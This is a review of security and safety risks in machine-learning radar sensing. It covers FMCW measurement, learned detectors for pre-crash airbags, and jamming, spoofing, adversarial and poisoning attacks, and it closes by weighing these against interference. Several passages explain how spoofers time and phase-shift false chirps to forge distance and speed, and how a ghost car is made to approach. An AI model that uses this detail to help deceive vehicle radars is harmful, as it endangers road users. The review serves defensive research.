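# Security and safety risks of machine learning in radar sensing

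## How radar measures a scene and where neural networks come in

Radar sends out radio waves and measures their echoes to determine an object's distance, direction and speed toward or away from the radar. Darkness, fog and smoke hardly affect it, but they can prevent a camera or a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, from detecting objects. For decades, engineers wrote the rules that turn echoes into detections by hand. Neural networks, which learn such rules from recorded examples, now do part of that work, and their outputs can inform decisions about braking a car, calling an ambulance or stopping a robot.

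Security deals with deliberate attempts to make a radar system give a wrong output. Safety covers every wrong output that could hurt someone, whatever the cause, including an attacker, another radar on the same frequency, an echo that bounced off a wall before reaching the radar, or a situation missing from the training data. A radar measures a scene only through the radio energy that reaches its antennas, and a neural network receives only the numbers that earlier processing computes from that energy. How the output can go wrong therefore depends on how the measurement works.

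### Distance, speed and direction

Most small radars in cars, homes and robots are frequency-modulated continuous-wave (FMCW) radars, which send a tone of steadily rising frequency and compare the echo with it. Each sweep is called a chirp. *Radar-Inertial Odometry For Computationally Constrained Aerial Navigation* (Michalczyk, 2025), a doctoral thesis on navigating drones by radar, explains how this works in chip-sized sensors. These sensors mostly operate between 76 and 81 GHz, at a wavelength of about 4 millimetres.

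While the echo travels out and back, the transmitter's frequency keeps climbing. When the echo arrives, the outgoing tone is therefore higher than the incoming one, and the gap grows with distance. The receiver mixes the two signals, which leaves an oscillation at exactly that difference, the beat frequency:

f = 2RS/c

R is the distance (range) to the object, S is the slope of the chirp and c is the speed of light. The wave takes 2R/c to make the round trip, and in that time the transmitted frequency rises by 2RS/c. If a car is 50 metres ahead and the chirp rises by 20 MHz every microsecond, the wave travels the 100 metres there and back in about 0.33 microseconds, while the transmitted frequency rises by about 6.7 MHz. A beat frequency of 6.7 MHz therefore corresponds to a distance of 50 metres, and each further metre adds roughly 0.13 MHz.

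Several objects produce several beats at once. A Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, can separate the beats if the objects are at least c/2B apart, where B is the frequency span of the chirp. For a span of 1.5 GHz, this minimum separation is 10 centimetres.

The receiver converts delay into distance without establishing where the signal came from. A copy of the chirp that arrives a tenth of a microsecond late makes the object appear 15 metres farther away, whether the delay arose in flight or in someone's electronics.

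Measuring speed requires more than one chirp. If the next chirp starts 60 microseconds later and the car is approaching at 10 metres per second, the car moves 0.6 millimetres between chirps, too little to change the beat frequency noticeably. But the round trip becomes 1.2 millimetres shorter, nearly a third of a wavelength, which shifts the phase of the echo (the point in its cycle at which the wave arrives) by about 110 degrees. The phase shift is Δφ = 4πvT/λ, where v is the radial speed, T is the time between chirps and λ is the wavelength. A second Fourier transform, taken across a run of chirps, measures how fast the phase changes, which gives the speed. Longer runs can distinguish smaller differences in speed, and 512 chirps at this spacing can separate speeds about 0.06 metres per second apart. The radar measures only motion along the line of sight, so a car that crosses at a right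 angle has a radial speed near zero.

The radar also measures direction from a phase difference, between antennas. A wave arriving from the side reaches one antenna slightly before its neighbour, and the phase difference is Δφ = 2πd sin θ/λ for antennas a distance d apart and an object at angle θ. With antennas half a wavelength apart, an object 30 degrees off centre produces a difference of a quarter cycle. More antennas measure angle more finely, but each one needs its own receiving circuit. Designers therefore let several transmitters take turns, so that three transmitters and four receivers behave like twelve antennas.

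Cheap sensors still measure angle poorly. Michalczyk rates distance and radial speed as the most precise measurements from small FMCW radars, and based his navigation method on distances because the angles were too poor to trust. At 50 metres, an error of one degree shifts an object's measured position sideways by almost 90 centimetres, about a quarter of a traffic lane.

### From raw samples to a decision

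The radar stores its raw samples in a three-dimensional block, usually called the data cube, whose dimensions are samples within a chirp, successive chirps, and antennas. The first two Fourier transforms turn it into a range-Doppler map, a grid showing how much energy returned from each distance and radial speed. Processing across the antennas produces a range-angle map, which is closer to a picture of the scene from above.

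Most cells of such a map hold only noise, so the next step is to apply a threshold. The usual detector is called constant false alarm rate, or CFAR. For each cell, it averages the power in the surrounding cells, leaving out the closest neighbours because they may contain part of the same echo. It keeps the cell only if its power exceeds that average by a factor α. Michalczyk gives the factor as α = N(P^(−1/N) − 1), where N is the number of cells in the average and P is the false-alarm probability that the designer accepts. With 20 cells and a probability of one in a million, α is about 20, so an echo has to be about twenty times as strong as its surroundings. Because the threshold rises with the background, CFAR can miss a faint echo, such as one from a pedestrian beside a truck, when the cells around it contain a lot of energy. Michalczyk notes evidence that CFAR works poorly in cluttered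 surroundings, and says that researchers are looking for replacements.

Values that pass the threshold become a radar point cloud, a list of detections that each have a position, speed and strength. A clustering step groups points that seem to belong to one object. A tracker then follows each object across measurement cycles, predicting its position and correcting the prediction when new detections arrive. Finally, a rule decides, for example, that the vehicle should brake because an oncoming car is predicted to cross its path.

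A neural network can be used at almost any step of this process. *RaMOD* (2026) detects moving objects in raw radar cubes recorded from a moving vehicle. *On Learning Spatial Structure from Pre-Beamforming Per-Antenna Range-Doppler Radar Measurements* (2026) gives a network the separate map from each antenna before any angle calculation, so the network has to extract direction itself. Other designs replace only one step. *RF-LEGO* (2026) combines learned modules with conventional signal processing. The earlier work it cites includes a learned version of CFAR from 2019, a learned angle estimator and a learned tracking filter.

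Applying a neural network before thresholding preserves information that thresholding would discard. Leitgeb, Puchleitner and colleagues (2026) note in *RADE-Net* that thresholding leaves very few points per object, especially for pedestrians and cyclists. Their network uses Fourier-transformed data with four dimensions: distance, horizontal angle, speed and elevation. They reduce each frame from 260 megabytes to 21 by keeping, for each distance and horizontal direction, only the strongest return at every speed and at every elevation. On K-Radar, a large public collection of driving scenes in varied weather, they report a 16.7% improvement over the collection's baseline and 6.5% over other radar-only models. The compression step alone took about 1.1 seconds per frame in unoptimised code, which is too slow for a braking system.

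*Gamma-Based Statistical Modeling for Extended Target Detection in mmWave Automotive Radar* (2025) also describes neural networks as much better at detection than classical methods, but adds that their outputs are hard to explain, that their developers mostly work in controlled environments, and that they are hard to run on the small processors in automotive radars.

The position of the network in the processing chain also matters for security. A network that works on point clouds never receives returns too weak to pass the threshold, while a network that works on the whole map does. Applying the network earlier therefore gives it more evidence about a cyclist, but also gives an attacker more numbers to disturb. Experiments are needed to determine which effect is larger.

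### Where a wrong output can injure someone

Radar outputs affect people's physical safety in several settings, and in each one the system can miss a real event or report one that did not happen.

| Use | What the output decides | If it misses a real event | If it reports a false one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emergency braking | Whether the car brakes by itself | The car hits the obstacle | Sudden braking, with a risk of a collision from behind |
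| Pre-crash airbag and seat-belt activation | Whether restraints act before impact | Protection comes later or fits the seating position badly | An airbag fires without a crash |
| Fall monitoring | Whether to call for help | A person lies on the floor unattended | Carers learn to ignore the alarm |
| Vital-sign monitoring | Whether breathing or heartbeat looks normal | Treatment comes too late | Treatment that nobody needed |
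| Children left in cars | Whether to raise an alarm | The child stays in a hot car | Parents switch the function off |
| Robot safety zones | Whether a machine slows or stops | The machine strikes a person | Stoppages, and pressure to disable the guard |
| Passenger screening | Where staff should search | A weapon passes | A needless body search |

In *Spoofing Wireless Sensing with Metasurface-based Physical Deepfakes*, Kortz, Natarajkumar and colleagues (2026) list uses of radio sensing, by Wi-Fi as well as radar, that include detecting falls, detecting children left in cars, monitoring vital signs and helping factory robots avoid collisions. They warn that falsified vital signs could lead to wrong medical treatment. *From High-SNR Radar Signal to ECG* (2025) presents a learned model that reconstructs an electrocardiogram, the trace of the heart's electrical activity, from a radar signal.

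In most rows of the table, a person can still correct a false report. For example, a carer can look into the room, or a guard can find nothing and let the passenger through. Nobody can correct a false report to an airbag system before it acts.

### A learned detector for the last metres before a crash

Current restraint systems react after a collision has begun. In *Anchor-Based AI Approach for Pre-Crash Object Detection Utilizing Micro-Doppler Signatures*, Zaumseil, Engert and colleagues (2026) aim to detect the other vehicle before contact, so that airbags and seat belts, which they describe as irreversible safety systems, have time to adapt to the coming impact. The detector converts the point cloud into a top-down image of the scene, in which the three colour channels represent distance, radial speed and echo strength. A network adapted from camera and lidar work then draws a box around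 the vehicle and estimates its position, size and heading. A small second network estimates its speed.

The design uses a single measurement cycle and no tracking. A tracker needs several cycles to settle, and a car that emerges from behind an obstacle a few metres away may not allow enough time for that. The production radar in the study has a cycle of about 50 milliseconds, during which a car at 30 km/h travels about 40 centimetres. Using a single cycle makes detection faster, but the detector cannot use earlier cycles to check whether an object has moved plausibly.

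In the main experiment, a high-resolution research radar stood still while one target vehicle drove set paths towards and past it at 20 km/h. The researchers trained on 8,062 of the 11,304 recorded frames and tested on the other 3,242, which came from complete runs kept out of training. The hardest runs were the overlap cases, in which the approaching car would have at least partly struck the front of the radar's vehicle. In these runs, the radar receives reflections from little except the car's front edge, and signals that bounce back and forth at close range add ghost targets, which are detections where there is no real object.

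When the centre of the target was less than 5 metres away, the network missed it in 29 of 208 overlap frames (13.94%). Zaumseil and colleagues then trained and ran the network on thickened images, in which each pixel takes the strongest value in its immediate neighbourhood. Misses fell to 4 of 208 (1.92%). Between 5 and 12 metres, they rose from none to two in 479 frames. The improvement is large at the range where misses matter most, but it rests on a small number of runs. Neighbouring frames in a run also resemble each other, so 208 frames provide less evidence than 208 separate encounters would.

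A further test examined how much the network depends on echoes from the wheels. The top of a rolling wheel moves at twice the speed of the car, while the point touching the road stands still, which produces a spread of measured speeds called a micro-Doppler signature. The researchers took the network they had trained on unedited recordings, without the thickening step, and tested it on edited ones. Setting the wheel speeds equal to the speed of the body raised misses in the close overlap frames from 29 to 36. Deleting the wheel detections raised misses to 72, more than a third of the frames, although the data still included the body of the car. Part of that rise may have occurred because the network had not been trained on cars without wheels. Even so, the network can miss a real, nearby vehicle when one component of its echo changes.

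On production radars, the network had mixed results compared with conventional tracking. Four corner sensors on a parked test car recorded a vehicle moving at 10 to 30 km/h. In six example runs, the network usually located the vehicle more accurately than the standard tracker and about as accurately as an advanced research tracker, but its heading estimates were less steady. In one evasive manoeuvre, its typical heading error was 18.3 degrees, compared with 5.2 for the research tracker. Such errors can cause a system to predict a false collision or miss a real one.

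The study reports missed vehicles and estimation errors but not the rate of false alarms, which matters as much as misses for an airbag. It tested a single target at low speed, with no attacker, and Zaumseil and colleagues call for tests with other vehicle types. Their results are fair evidence that radar and a network could detect a car in time, but they are not enough to justify letting that network trigger an airbag.

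Engert, Zaumseil and Brandmeier (2026), part of the same group, address the heading problem in *Physics-Based Plausibility Assessment of AI-Predicted Vehicle Parameters for Automotive Radar* by adding a check after the network. A physical model uses the predicted box to calculate which sides of the car should face the radar, how strong their echoes should be and how many detections should fall along each edge, with extra ones at the wheels. The check measures how far the actual point cloud differs from this expected pattern, rotates the box through a range of angles and keeps the angle that fits best. On 1,192 real frames, this improved heading accuracy by about 19% without changing the network.

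### Kinds of attack

Jamming floods a radar's receiver with noise so that it misses real objects. Because the CFAR threshold rises with the background noise, a jammer can hide an object without overwhelming the electronics, by raising the noise until the object's echo falls below the threshold. Spoofing makes a radar receive signals that imitate echoes from an object that is absent or somewhere else. This is possible because the radar computes distance from the beat frequency, which depends on the signal's delay, and speed from the phase shift between chirps. An attacker who sets the delay and phase shift can therefore make an object appear at a chosen distance and speed. Such false objects, called ghost targets, also arise without an attacker, from multiple reflections or from interference between radars.

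Jamming and spoofing are older than neural networks and also work against hand-written rules. An adversarial input is one crafted to make a model give a wrong output. *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on radio sensing, gives the condition as ‖δ‖ < ε and f(x + δ) ≠ f(x). Here f is the model, x is the genuine input and δ is a disturbance whose size stays below a small limit ε, so a change too slight to attract notice alters the output. Such inputs work because a network with thousands of input values can respond strongly to particular combinations of tiny changes that would never occur together by chance.

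How easily an attacker finds such a combination depends on what he knows. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a classification published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates white-box from black-box attacks. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the target's design and parameters and can calculate which changes will have the most effect. In a black-box attack, he lacks that knowledge and has to probe the system with queries, or develop the attack on his own model and hope it also works on the target. Data poisoning happens earlier, when someone tampers with the training data or its labels so that the trained model misbehaves. Han and colleagues describe a simple form in which the attacker swaps labels, for example so that recordings of falls are labelled as people sitting down.

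### Deceiving the model or the measurement

The choice of defence depends on how deep a deception goes, which these categories barely describe. Kortz and colleagues offer a useful scheme, intended for any sensor, that describes sensing as a chain: an event produces a signal at the sensor, the sensor turns the signal into a measurement, processing extracts features from the measurement, and a model infers an event from the features. For a bedroom radar, the event might be a person falling. The signal is the set of echoes at the antennas, the measurement is the data cube, and the features are patterns of distance and speed over time. The inferred event is the word "fall" sent to the carer's phone.

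Suppose the room is empty and an attacker wants to trigger the fall alarm. In inference-level deception, the attacker introduces a disturbance that makes the model report a fall even though the measurement does not resemble one. In measurement-level deception, the attacker tries to make the data cube match what a real fall would produce, to within the sensor's measurement error. This causes a false alarm even with a perfect classifier, because "fall" is the correct output for that measurement. Kortz and colleagues place a middle level between these, at which the extracted features match those of a fall but the underlying measurement does not. They reached the idea through experiments on Wi-Fi sensing with a metasurface, a panel whose reflection a computer can switch.

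Better training can help against inference-level deception, since the fault lies in the model. Checks that compare the model's output with the measurement should also help in principle, but Engert and colleagues have so far tested theirs only on ordinary errors, not on attacks. Such a check would not catch a well-forged measurement, because the detected car would match the observed points. Detecting the forgery requires information from outside the measurement, such as a camera, a second radar in another place, or a variation in the transmitted signal that the forger cannot predict.

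Measurement-level deception is also much harder, because a forger has to get distance, speed, strength and direction right together, at every antenna and for the whole event. Many spoofing attacks produce only a handful of detections at a plausible distance and speed. Software that receives only the point cloud may accept these, even though the raw samples would look wrong if examined. A product's exposure therefore depends partly on how much of the measurement reaches the stage where it is checked.

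### Points of entry

An attacker can act on the chain at five places. They can transmit their own signals towards the radar, which they can try without access to the device or knowledge of its software. They can also alter the scene with a reflector, an unusually shaped object or a switchable surface, so that the radar's own chirp comes back changed. A receiver that searches for foreign signals finds none in this case, because there is no foreign transmitter.

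An attacker who controls the data link between the sensor and the computer can alter data far more precisely than over radio, where noise and timing cause problems. They can rewrite individual values in a map or delete a pedestrian from the point cloud. Access to the software, through an update or a stolen maintenance account, lets them change the thresholds or the network itself. They can also tamper with the training data before the product exists, and a single poisoned dataset can affect every device whose model was trained on it.

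Experiments on adversarial inputs often assume more access than their titles suggest. The survey by Han and colleagues covers attacks on systems that recognise human activity from Wi-Fi or Doppler signals. The first three, published between 2020 and 2022, all changed the data digitally after reception. Later work, including the Wi-Fi experiments of 2026, has carried out attacks in physical space. A digital attack shows that a model has a weakness, but an attacker who can write to the data link has simpler options than computing a careful disturbance, such as deleting an object from the list of detected objects.

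## Four views of the danger

Researchers largely agree on how an attacker can deceive a radar and how a radar can fail without an attack. They disagree about which of these failures will injure people, and so about what engineers should work on first. The literature contains four main views, which overlap more than their wording suggests. One researcher, Miroslav Pajic of Duke University, has co-written work on both sides of the main dispute.

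### Radar networks are an exploitable weakness

Researchers who build attacks often start from the network. Ozbulak, Vandersmissen and colleagues at Ghent University attacked networks that recognise hand gestures from a small FMCW radar (*Investigating the significance of adversarial attacks and their relation to interpretability*, 2021). These networks receive range-Doppler maps as a sequence of single-colour images. They belong to the same family as the networks that recognise photographs, and they share a weakness that researchers already knew from image recognition. Developers train such a network by calculating how a small change in each parameter would change its error. An attacker can do the same calculation for the input to find small changes to the map that would push the output towards a wrong answer.

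Keeping the network secret may not help much. Ozbulak and colleagues also consider black-box attackers, some of whom know neither its design nor its training data and use a similar model to develop their attacks. The consequences can also reach beyond the home, since a system that recognises activities may switch on a light, but may also call the police to a break-in or an ambulance to a medical emergency.

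In 2021, the Ghent group wrote that no available defence reliably stopped all adversarial inputs, and that researchers had found many of the proposed defences ineffective. This criticism still applies. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that adversarial training, which mixes adversarial inputs into the training data, is resource-intensive and can still fail against an unfamiliar attack.

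Pajic argues that car radars are vulnerable to spoofing. They used to have some accidental protection, because two cars rarely use exactly the same radar settings and earlier spoofing systems had to know the target's settings in advance. Pajic compares this to trying to block someone's radio programme without knowing the station. MadRadar, a spoofing system his group presented in January 2024, works out the settings by itself. Kingery (2024), in *Engineers Develop Hack to Make Automotive Radar Hallucinate*, an article from Duke's engineering school, quotes Pajic's conclusion about current radars: "we need to fundamentally change how we design them". The group wants manufacturers to start now by varying the radar's settings over time and adding checks to the processing.

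These arguments support adversarial testing before deployment. Ordinary test recordings contain no adversarial inputs, so a network can score well on them and still be vulnerable to such inputs. *A Survey of Wireless Sensing Security from a Role-Based View* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reviews more than 200 publications and warns that practitioners who lack an overview of the field may overlook critical risks when they build a system. It covers physical attacks on networks, such as TileMask, which uses passive reflections to make a detection network miss an object.

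Some of this evidence points to weaknesses in radar systems as a whole, not only in their neural networks. MadRadar deceives the radar's signal processing, whether or not a neural network comes after it. The Ghent group lists three entry points for an attack on a smart home. Two are behind the antenna, one on the link to the home server and one just before the neural network, and an attacker at either point has simpler options than an adversarial input. The arguments make a good case for testing radar systems against attackers, but a less complete case that the neural network needs this testing most.

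### Most attacks fail before they reach the brakes

A false detection does no damage until a machine acts on it. Zhang, Luo, Pajic and colleagues (2025) write in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), a survey of sensor attacks on cars, ground robots and drones, that "sensor perturbations matter only if they survive fusion and downstream modules".

The survey draws on 121 papers. For each attack, the researchers drew a graph that runs from the injected signal, through the errors it causes in detection, tracking and prediction, to a physical event such as a collision. Each link has a condition attached, and an attack that fails any necessary condition on its route injures nobody. Three conditions recur:

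- Precision: the attacker has to produce the intended error, although noise, weather and ignorance of the target's equipment all interfere.
- Continuity: the error has to last, because trackers tolerate a brief false detection or a brief gap.
- Closeness: the false or missing object has to be near enough to the vehicle's path to force a reaction.

Sustaining an attack over consecutive measurement cycles is harder than succeeding in one. If an attack works in 80% of cycles and each success is independent of the last, the chance that it works six times in a row is about 26%. Real successes are probably not independent, since an attacker who has the timing right in one cycle will often have it right in the next, but a single successful frame is still weak evidence that an attack would last through a whole approach.

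Radar attacks face further obstacles. A spoofed signal weakens with distance, hiding an object takes a strong signal, and shifting an object's apparent position takes an unbroken sequence of false echoes. In the survey's graphs, radar spoofing also leads to braking or collision only if the vehicle uses radar alone.

Zhang and colleagues also object to the way researchers test attacks. Many experiments connect a detector, a tracker and a predictor and treat the result as a vehicle. Real software has more special cases. In Apollo, the open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu, the neural predictor that earlier researchers attacked runs only when an object is close and the road has no clear lane markings. Apollo also smooths the paths of objects and may make no prediction for those that hardly move.

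Developers have reached a similar conclusion. For *A Systematic Study of Physical Sensor Attack Hardness* (2024), Kim, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues reported known attacks to the developers of three open-source packages that control drones and other robotic vehicles. Some developers replied that better hardware and well-tuned filters would counter the attacks. Others said the problem was the hardware designers' responsibility. Kim's team had some sympathy for these views at first, because it failed to reproduce six of twelve attacks from the literature.

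The team then searched for the missing prerequisites. The attacks needed 4.4 on average, many of which the original papers had not reported. Once the researchers met them in simulation and tuned the attacks, eleven of the twelve worked. In 30,059 logs from real users, an average of 57% of configurations met the requirements for an attack. Kim and colleagues therefore call the developers' confidence a misconception. The 57% figure probably overstates the danger, since half of the twelve attacks are worst-case versions that nobody has demonstrated physically, and the study covers sensors such as satellite navigation and gyroscopes, not radar. But the study does show that the conditions for an attack are not necessarily rare just because the attack is hard to reproduce.

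The survey leaves doubt about whether sensor fusion protects against attacks. Of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation, researchers had evaluated only four against a system that used fusion, which is an equally serious gap in the cases for danger and for safety. The later stages can also make an error worse. If a ghost target at medium distance moves convincingly, a predictor may forecast an imminent collision and cause the car to brake, even though the attacker never placed anything close to it.

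False radar points had a limited effect in the attacks that Zhou and colleagues simulated. They attribute this partly to filtering and confidence weighting, but still conclude that fusion "does not inherently guarantee robustness". Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) go further in *SoK*, a separate survey of 48 studies on road vehicles, writing that "attackers exploit the very redundancy meant to ensure safety". A fusion system needs a rule for deciding when two sensors have detected the same object. If an attacker makes two false detections agree, the system may assign the combined object a higher confidence than it would give either one alone. The disagreement with Zhang's group is partly about the attacker's capabilities, because deceiving two sensors together takes more equipment and better timing than deceiving one.

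### The radio measurement is the weak point

Kortz and colleagues see measurement-level deception as the main problem, because it misleads even a perfect classifier. They write that wireless sensing "inherently trusts physical observations of the radio environment".

Their argument has a precise form. Let M be the measurement that a real fall would produce and M′ the forged one. Let D be the difference between the two, and δ a tolerance set by the quality of the sensor's measurements. The forgery succeeds at the measurement level if

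D(M′, M) ≤ δ

A check that rejected such a forged measurement would tend to reject measurements of real falls too. Keeping the network secret does not prevent the attack, because the forger copies the event's measurement and does not need to know which features the network uses. Earlier spoofing attacks on wireless sensing typically imitated one feature, such as a Doppler shift. The attacker had to know that the system relied on that feature, and the rest of the measurement did not match the imitated event.

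The formula also suggests that noisy sensors with few antennas and frequencies are most at risk. A noisy sensor has a larger δ, so a rougher forgery will work, while each additional antenna or frequency gives the forger another value to match at the same time. Kortz and colleagues found that both factors determine how difficult the attack is.

This view has an older form in general sensor security. In *Risks of Trusting the Physics of Sensors*, Fu and Xu (2018) warned that software treats a sensor's output as if it were the physical quantity being measured. One of their examples is a music video whose sound alters the readings of a phone's motion sensor. Encryption cannot correct this, because a secure processor will sign false readings as well as true ones. They wanted sensors to pass on evidence about the quality of their readings, and systems to stay safe when one component's output is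 wrong. More recent work by Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, including Xu, still describes the understanding of weaknesses in sensor hardware as "fragmented". In most of the 2018 examples, the false signal enters by an unintended route. Getting a false signal into a radar is easier, because the antenna is designed to receive signals of this kind.

How widely the argument applies depends on how often an attacker can achieve a full forgery. Kortz and colleagues studied Wi-Fi sensing and assumed that an attacker can place a panel in the victim's surroundings while nothing else happens there. The panel adds reflections but cannot remove the existing static ones. These conditions suit faking a fall in a quiet room better than hiding a real one, though hiding one would usually be more dangerous. Any forgery that falls short of the measurement level leaves inconsistencies, so the quality of the network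 and its checks matters again.

### Ordinary failures will hurt more people

Radar engineers point to interference between car radars, a hazard that grows as more cars carry them. Bazzi, Miccoli and colleagues (2026), who include an engineer from the chip maker NXP, discuss the problem in *Analysis of Proactive Uncoordinated Techniques to Mitigate Interference in FMCW Automotive Radars*. They observe that regulators are requiring more driver-assistance functions, and therefore more radars, which share a limited band with loose rules and no coordination. They call interference "not critical today" but expect dense traffic to bring a high risk of malfunction. The industry is already proposing additional bands, notably around 140 GHz.

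If the two radars' chirps differ, interference usually raises the background noise, which shortens the radar's detection range. If the chirps are alike, one radar's signal can resemble an echo in the other and produce a ghost target. Jamming and spoofing cause the same effects deliberately. Bazzi and colleagues call the two radars "attacker" and "victim", but explain that they do not mean a deliberate act. *Automotive Radar Performance in Environments with Multiple Interference Sources* (2026) describes a "pronounced vulnerability" to interference and predicts that most cars will have radar.

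Sources differ on how often similar chirps meet. In the Duke account of MadRadar, two cars are unlikely to share exactly the same settings. Bazzi and colleagues argue that manufacturers use a limited number of configurations, so similar signals will probably meet often. Both can be right, since two chirps may be close enough to produce a ghost target without being identical.

Safety engineers also consider failures that can occur without a second radar. They use the term *safety of the intended functionality* for the absence of unreasonable risk from a system that has not broken down but performs inadequately in some situation. *SAFERad* (2025) applies this idea to radar points. Developers filter out doubtful points to suppress false detections, and accept losing some real ones. For a function that must stay below a fixed number of errors per hour, *SAFERad* rejects this tradeoff and requires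 the system to consider "every true positive point whose disregard may lead to injuries". This is a problem for defenses that rely on filtering to handle attacks, because a filter that removes a ghost target can also remove a cyclist.

The argument for putting ordinary failures first is that every radar in dense traffic is exposed to other radars' signals, while few will ever be spoofed. This is reasonable, but Bazzi and colleagues do not compare interference with deliberate attack, so the ranking remains an inference. Fu and Xu point out that an attacker controls when errors occur, which is a reason for caution about the ranking. An average of one error in many thousand hours may be tolerable if errors occur at random, but intolerable if someone can cause one just as a car enters a bend.

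### Where the views agree

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the papers discuss different products. Zhang and colleagues write about vehicles that carry several kinds of sensor. The Ghent group studied a radar for the home, where people may choose radar because they do not want a camera. They then lack a second sensor that could expose a false reading. It is therefore consistent to believe that fusion protects most cars and that a bedroom radar has no comparable protection.

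The same radar can also have both a weak network and measurements that can be forged, and one remedy sometimes helps with more than one danger. The Duke group recommends randomly changing the radar's settings to prevent spoofing, while Bazzi and colleagues study random frequency changes to reduce interference. A carmaker could justify work on such changes without deciding whether attackers or other radars are the greater danger. The choice is harder for filters, as *SAFERad* shows, and for testing, because time used on adversarial inputs can't be used on rain, clutter or unusual vehicles.

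### Six disputed questions

1. Can an attacker deceive a radar over the air, in traffic and without knowing its settings? Pajic's group answers yes. The conditions in Zhang's survey set a higher standard, under which the deception also has to last, appear close to the car and change what the car does.

2. Does the neural network add a weakness of its own? The Ghent group's reasoning implies that it does, while Kortz's argument makes the network a secondary concern. Running the same physical attack against a network and against conventional processing would help to settle the matter.

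3. How exposed are small radars that monitor people? Many are edge devices that work without a second sensor, which favours the attacker. But an attacker may have to get into the room or close to it, and it is not obvious how many people would have a motive to do so.

4. How much protection does sensor fusion give? Zhang and colleagues treat it as a major obstacle to attacks on a single sensor, and Khan and colleagues as an additional target. The answer may depend on how much weight a particular system gives to radar when the camera disagrees or cannot see.

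5. How much do ordinary failures weigh against attacks? Engineers can estimate how often interference occurs. They have no comparable rate for attackers, who choose their targets and may become more numerous once equipment gets cheaper.

6. Can manufacturers and regulators rely on the defences and tests? A defence may stop only the attacks that its designers tried. A test has the same problem, and Kim's experience makes it worse: half of the attacks failed until the researchers found the right conditions, so a product may pass because the testers attacked it badly.

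## Can an attacker deceive a radar over the air?

Researchers have deceived radars over the air from as far as 100 metres away, without knowing the radars' settings in advance. But the radars were reference units and cheap sensors, and they were usually stationary. In some of the earlier experiments, a cable connected the radar to the attacker. How well the attacks would work on a car in traffic depends on which of these conditions they require.

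### Why timing is hard

An extra delay t moves an object's apparent position by ct/2, or 15 centimetres for each nanosecond. To put a false car within one car length of the intended spot, an attacker has to time the signal to within about 30 nanoseconds.

The attacker's signal also has to arrive while the radar is receiving. *Millimeter-Wave Automotive Radar Spoofing* (Ordean and Garcia, 2022) notes that a typical radar transmits and receives for only about 1% of each measurement cycle. Even during a chirp, most arrival times are useless to the attacker. The paper's test radar ignored signals that lagged its own chirp by 10 microseconds or more, which is the delay of an echo from 1.5 kilometres away.

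The attacker has to keep hitting this window, but the attacker's clock and the radar's never run at exactly the same rate. If the attacker's clock is fast by one part in a million, the false chirps arrive a microsecond earlier with each passing second, and the ghost appears to approach the radar at 150 metres per second. Keeping the ghost's speed correct to within 1 metre per second would require the two clocks to agree to about seven parts in a billion. Ordean and Garcia linked two radars of the same model by cable to start them together, but still had to resynchronise them regularly because their clocks drifted apart.

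Signal strength favours the attacker. The radar's signal spreads out on its way to an object, and the echo spreads out again on its way back, so the echo's strength falls with the fourth power of the distance. The attacker's signal makes only one trip, so its strength falls with the square. At twice the distance, the echo is 16 times weaker and the attacker's signal only 4 times weaker. Drowning out a real echo is therefore fairly easy. Imitating one takes more care, because software that compares strength with distance could flag a fake object that appears at 60 metres with the signal strength of a truck at 10 metres.

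### Why distance, speed and direction need separate forgeries

An attacker can forge a distance just by delaying the signal. Forging a speed requires much more precise timing, because the radar measures speed from the change in phase between chirps. If the chirps are 60 microseconds apart, a false speed of 1 metre per second corresponds to a phase change of about 11 degrees, which is a timing shift of 0.4 picoseconds at 77 GHz. The attacker's timing can therefore be accurate enough to place a ghost within centimetres of the intended distance but still give it a random speed.

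The two measurements also have to agree over time. Suppose an attacker gradually shortens the delay, so that a ghost car appears to approach from 60 metres, but does not change the phase. The radar would then measure a shrinking distance while the phase still indicated a stationary car. Software that compares the two measurements could reject the ghost without data from any other sensor.

Direction is harder to fake because the radar measures it by comparing the signals at its receiving antennas. An attacker with one transmitter can change the signal's delay and phase, but the change is the same at every antenna, so the differences between antennas still reveal the transmitter's direction. To make a ghost target appear in a chosen direction, the attacker needs several transmitters or one transmitter placed in that direction.

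Whether an attacker needs to fake a signal's direction depends on where the attacker is. A car directly ahead of the victim does not, because its signal already comes from the victim's lane. If a transmitter beside the road is 10 degrees off the radar's axis and does not fake its direction, its ghosts appear along that line. A ghost at 20 metres would be about 3.5 metres to the side, probably in another lane, while one at 5 metres would be less than a metre off centre.

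### From cables to the open air

The first attempts avoided most of these difficulties. *Who is in Control?* (Sun, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2020) reports that an attack from 2014 used a cable and a radar at 2.4 GHz, far below the frequencies of car radars. Yan, Xu and Liu presented attacks on the sensors of a production car at the hacker conference DEF CON in 2016. Sun and colleagues say that the radar signals in that work were simple noise, which the victim could easily detect. Sending noise is jamming, which requires none of the timing described above.

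In 2019, Miura and colleagues presented a low-cost attack that made a 24 GHz radar measure a false distance. Ordean and Garcia report that this attack, too, relied on a wire between attacker and victim. Komissarov and Wool point out in *Spoofing Attacks Against Vehicular FMCW Radar* (2021) that it also left the measured speed unchanged.

Komissarov and Wool designed an attack to forge distance and speed consistently. The attacker listens to the first few chirps of a frame, uses them to predict when the next ones will start, and sends false echoes for the rest of the frame. To produce the chosen speed, the attacker shifts the phase of each false chirp, after correcting for the difference between its clock and the radar's and for the real motion of the cars.

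In one test, the radar measured a car 60 metres ahead braking at 10 metres per second squared and reaching zero distance after about 3.5 seconds. In the other, the car seemed to accelerate away, which could lead an automatic system to speed up. The researchers ran each test 15 times, and the intended values fell within the spread of the measurements.

Both radars were programmable radios on a bench, connected by 15-metre cables and working at 1 GHz, although the paper calls these "real world scenarios". A cable removes the weak signals, stray reflections and aiming problems that an attacker faces on a road. The attacker also knew the radar's settings, and the real distance and relative speed never changed. The experiment is good evidence that one attacker can make distance and speed agree, but it does not show whether he could do so over the air.

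Sun and colleagues had already run an outdoor test, mounting a 60 GHz radar on the roof of a Lincoln test vehicle and driving it at about 16 km/h through an open parking lot, past transmitters at the side. They took the radar's waveform from its data sheet. They fed the radar's detections into the Apollo driving software to see what the car would have done.

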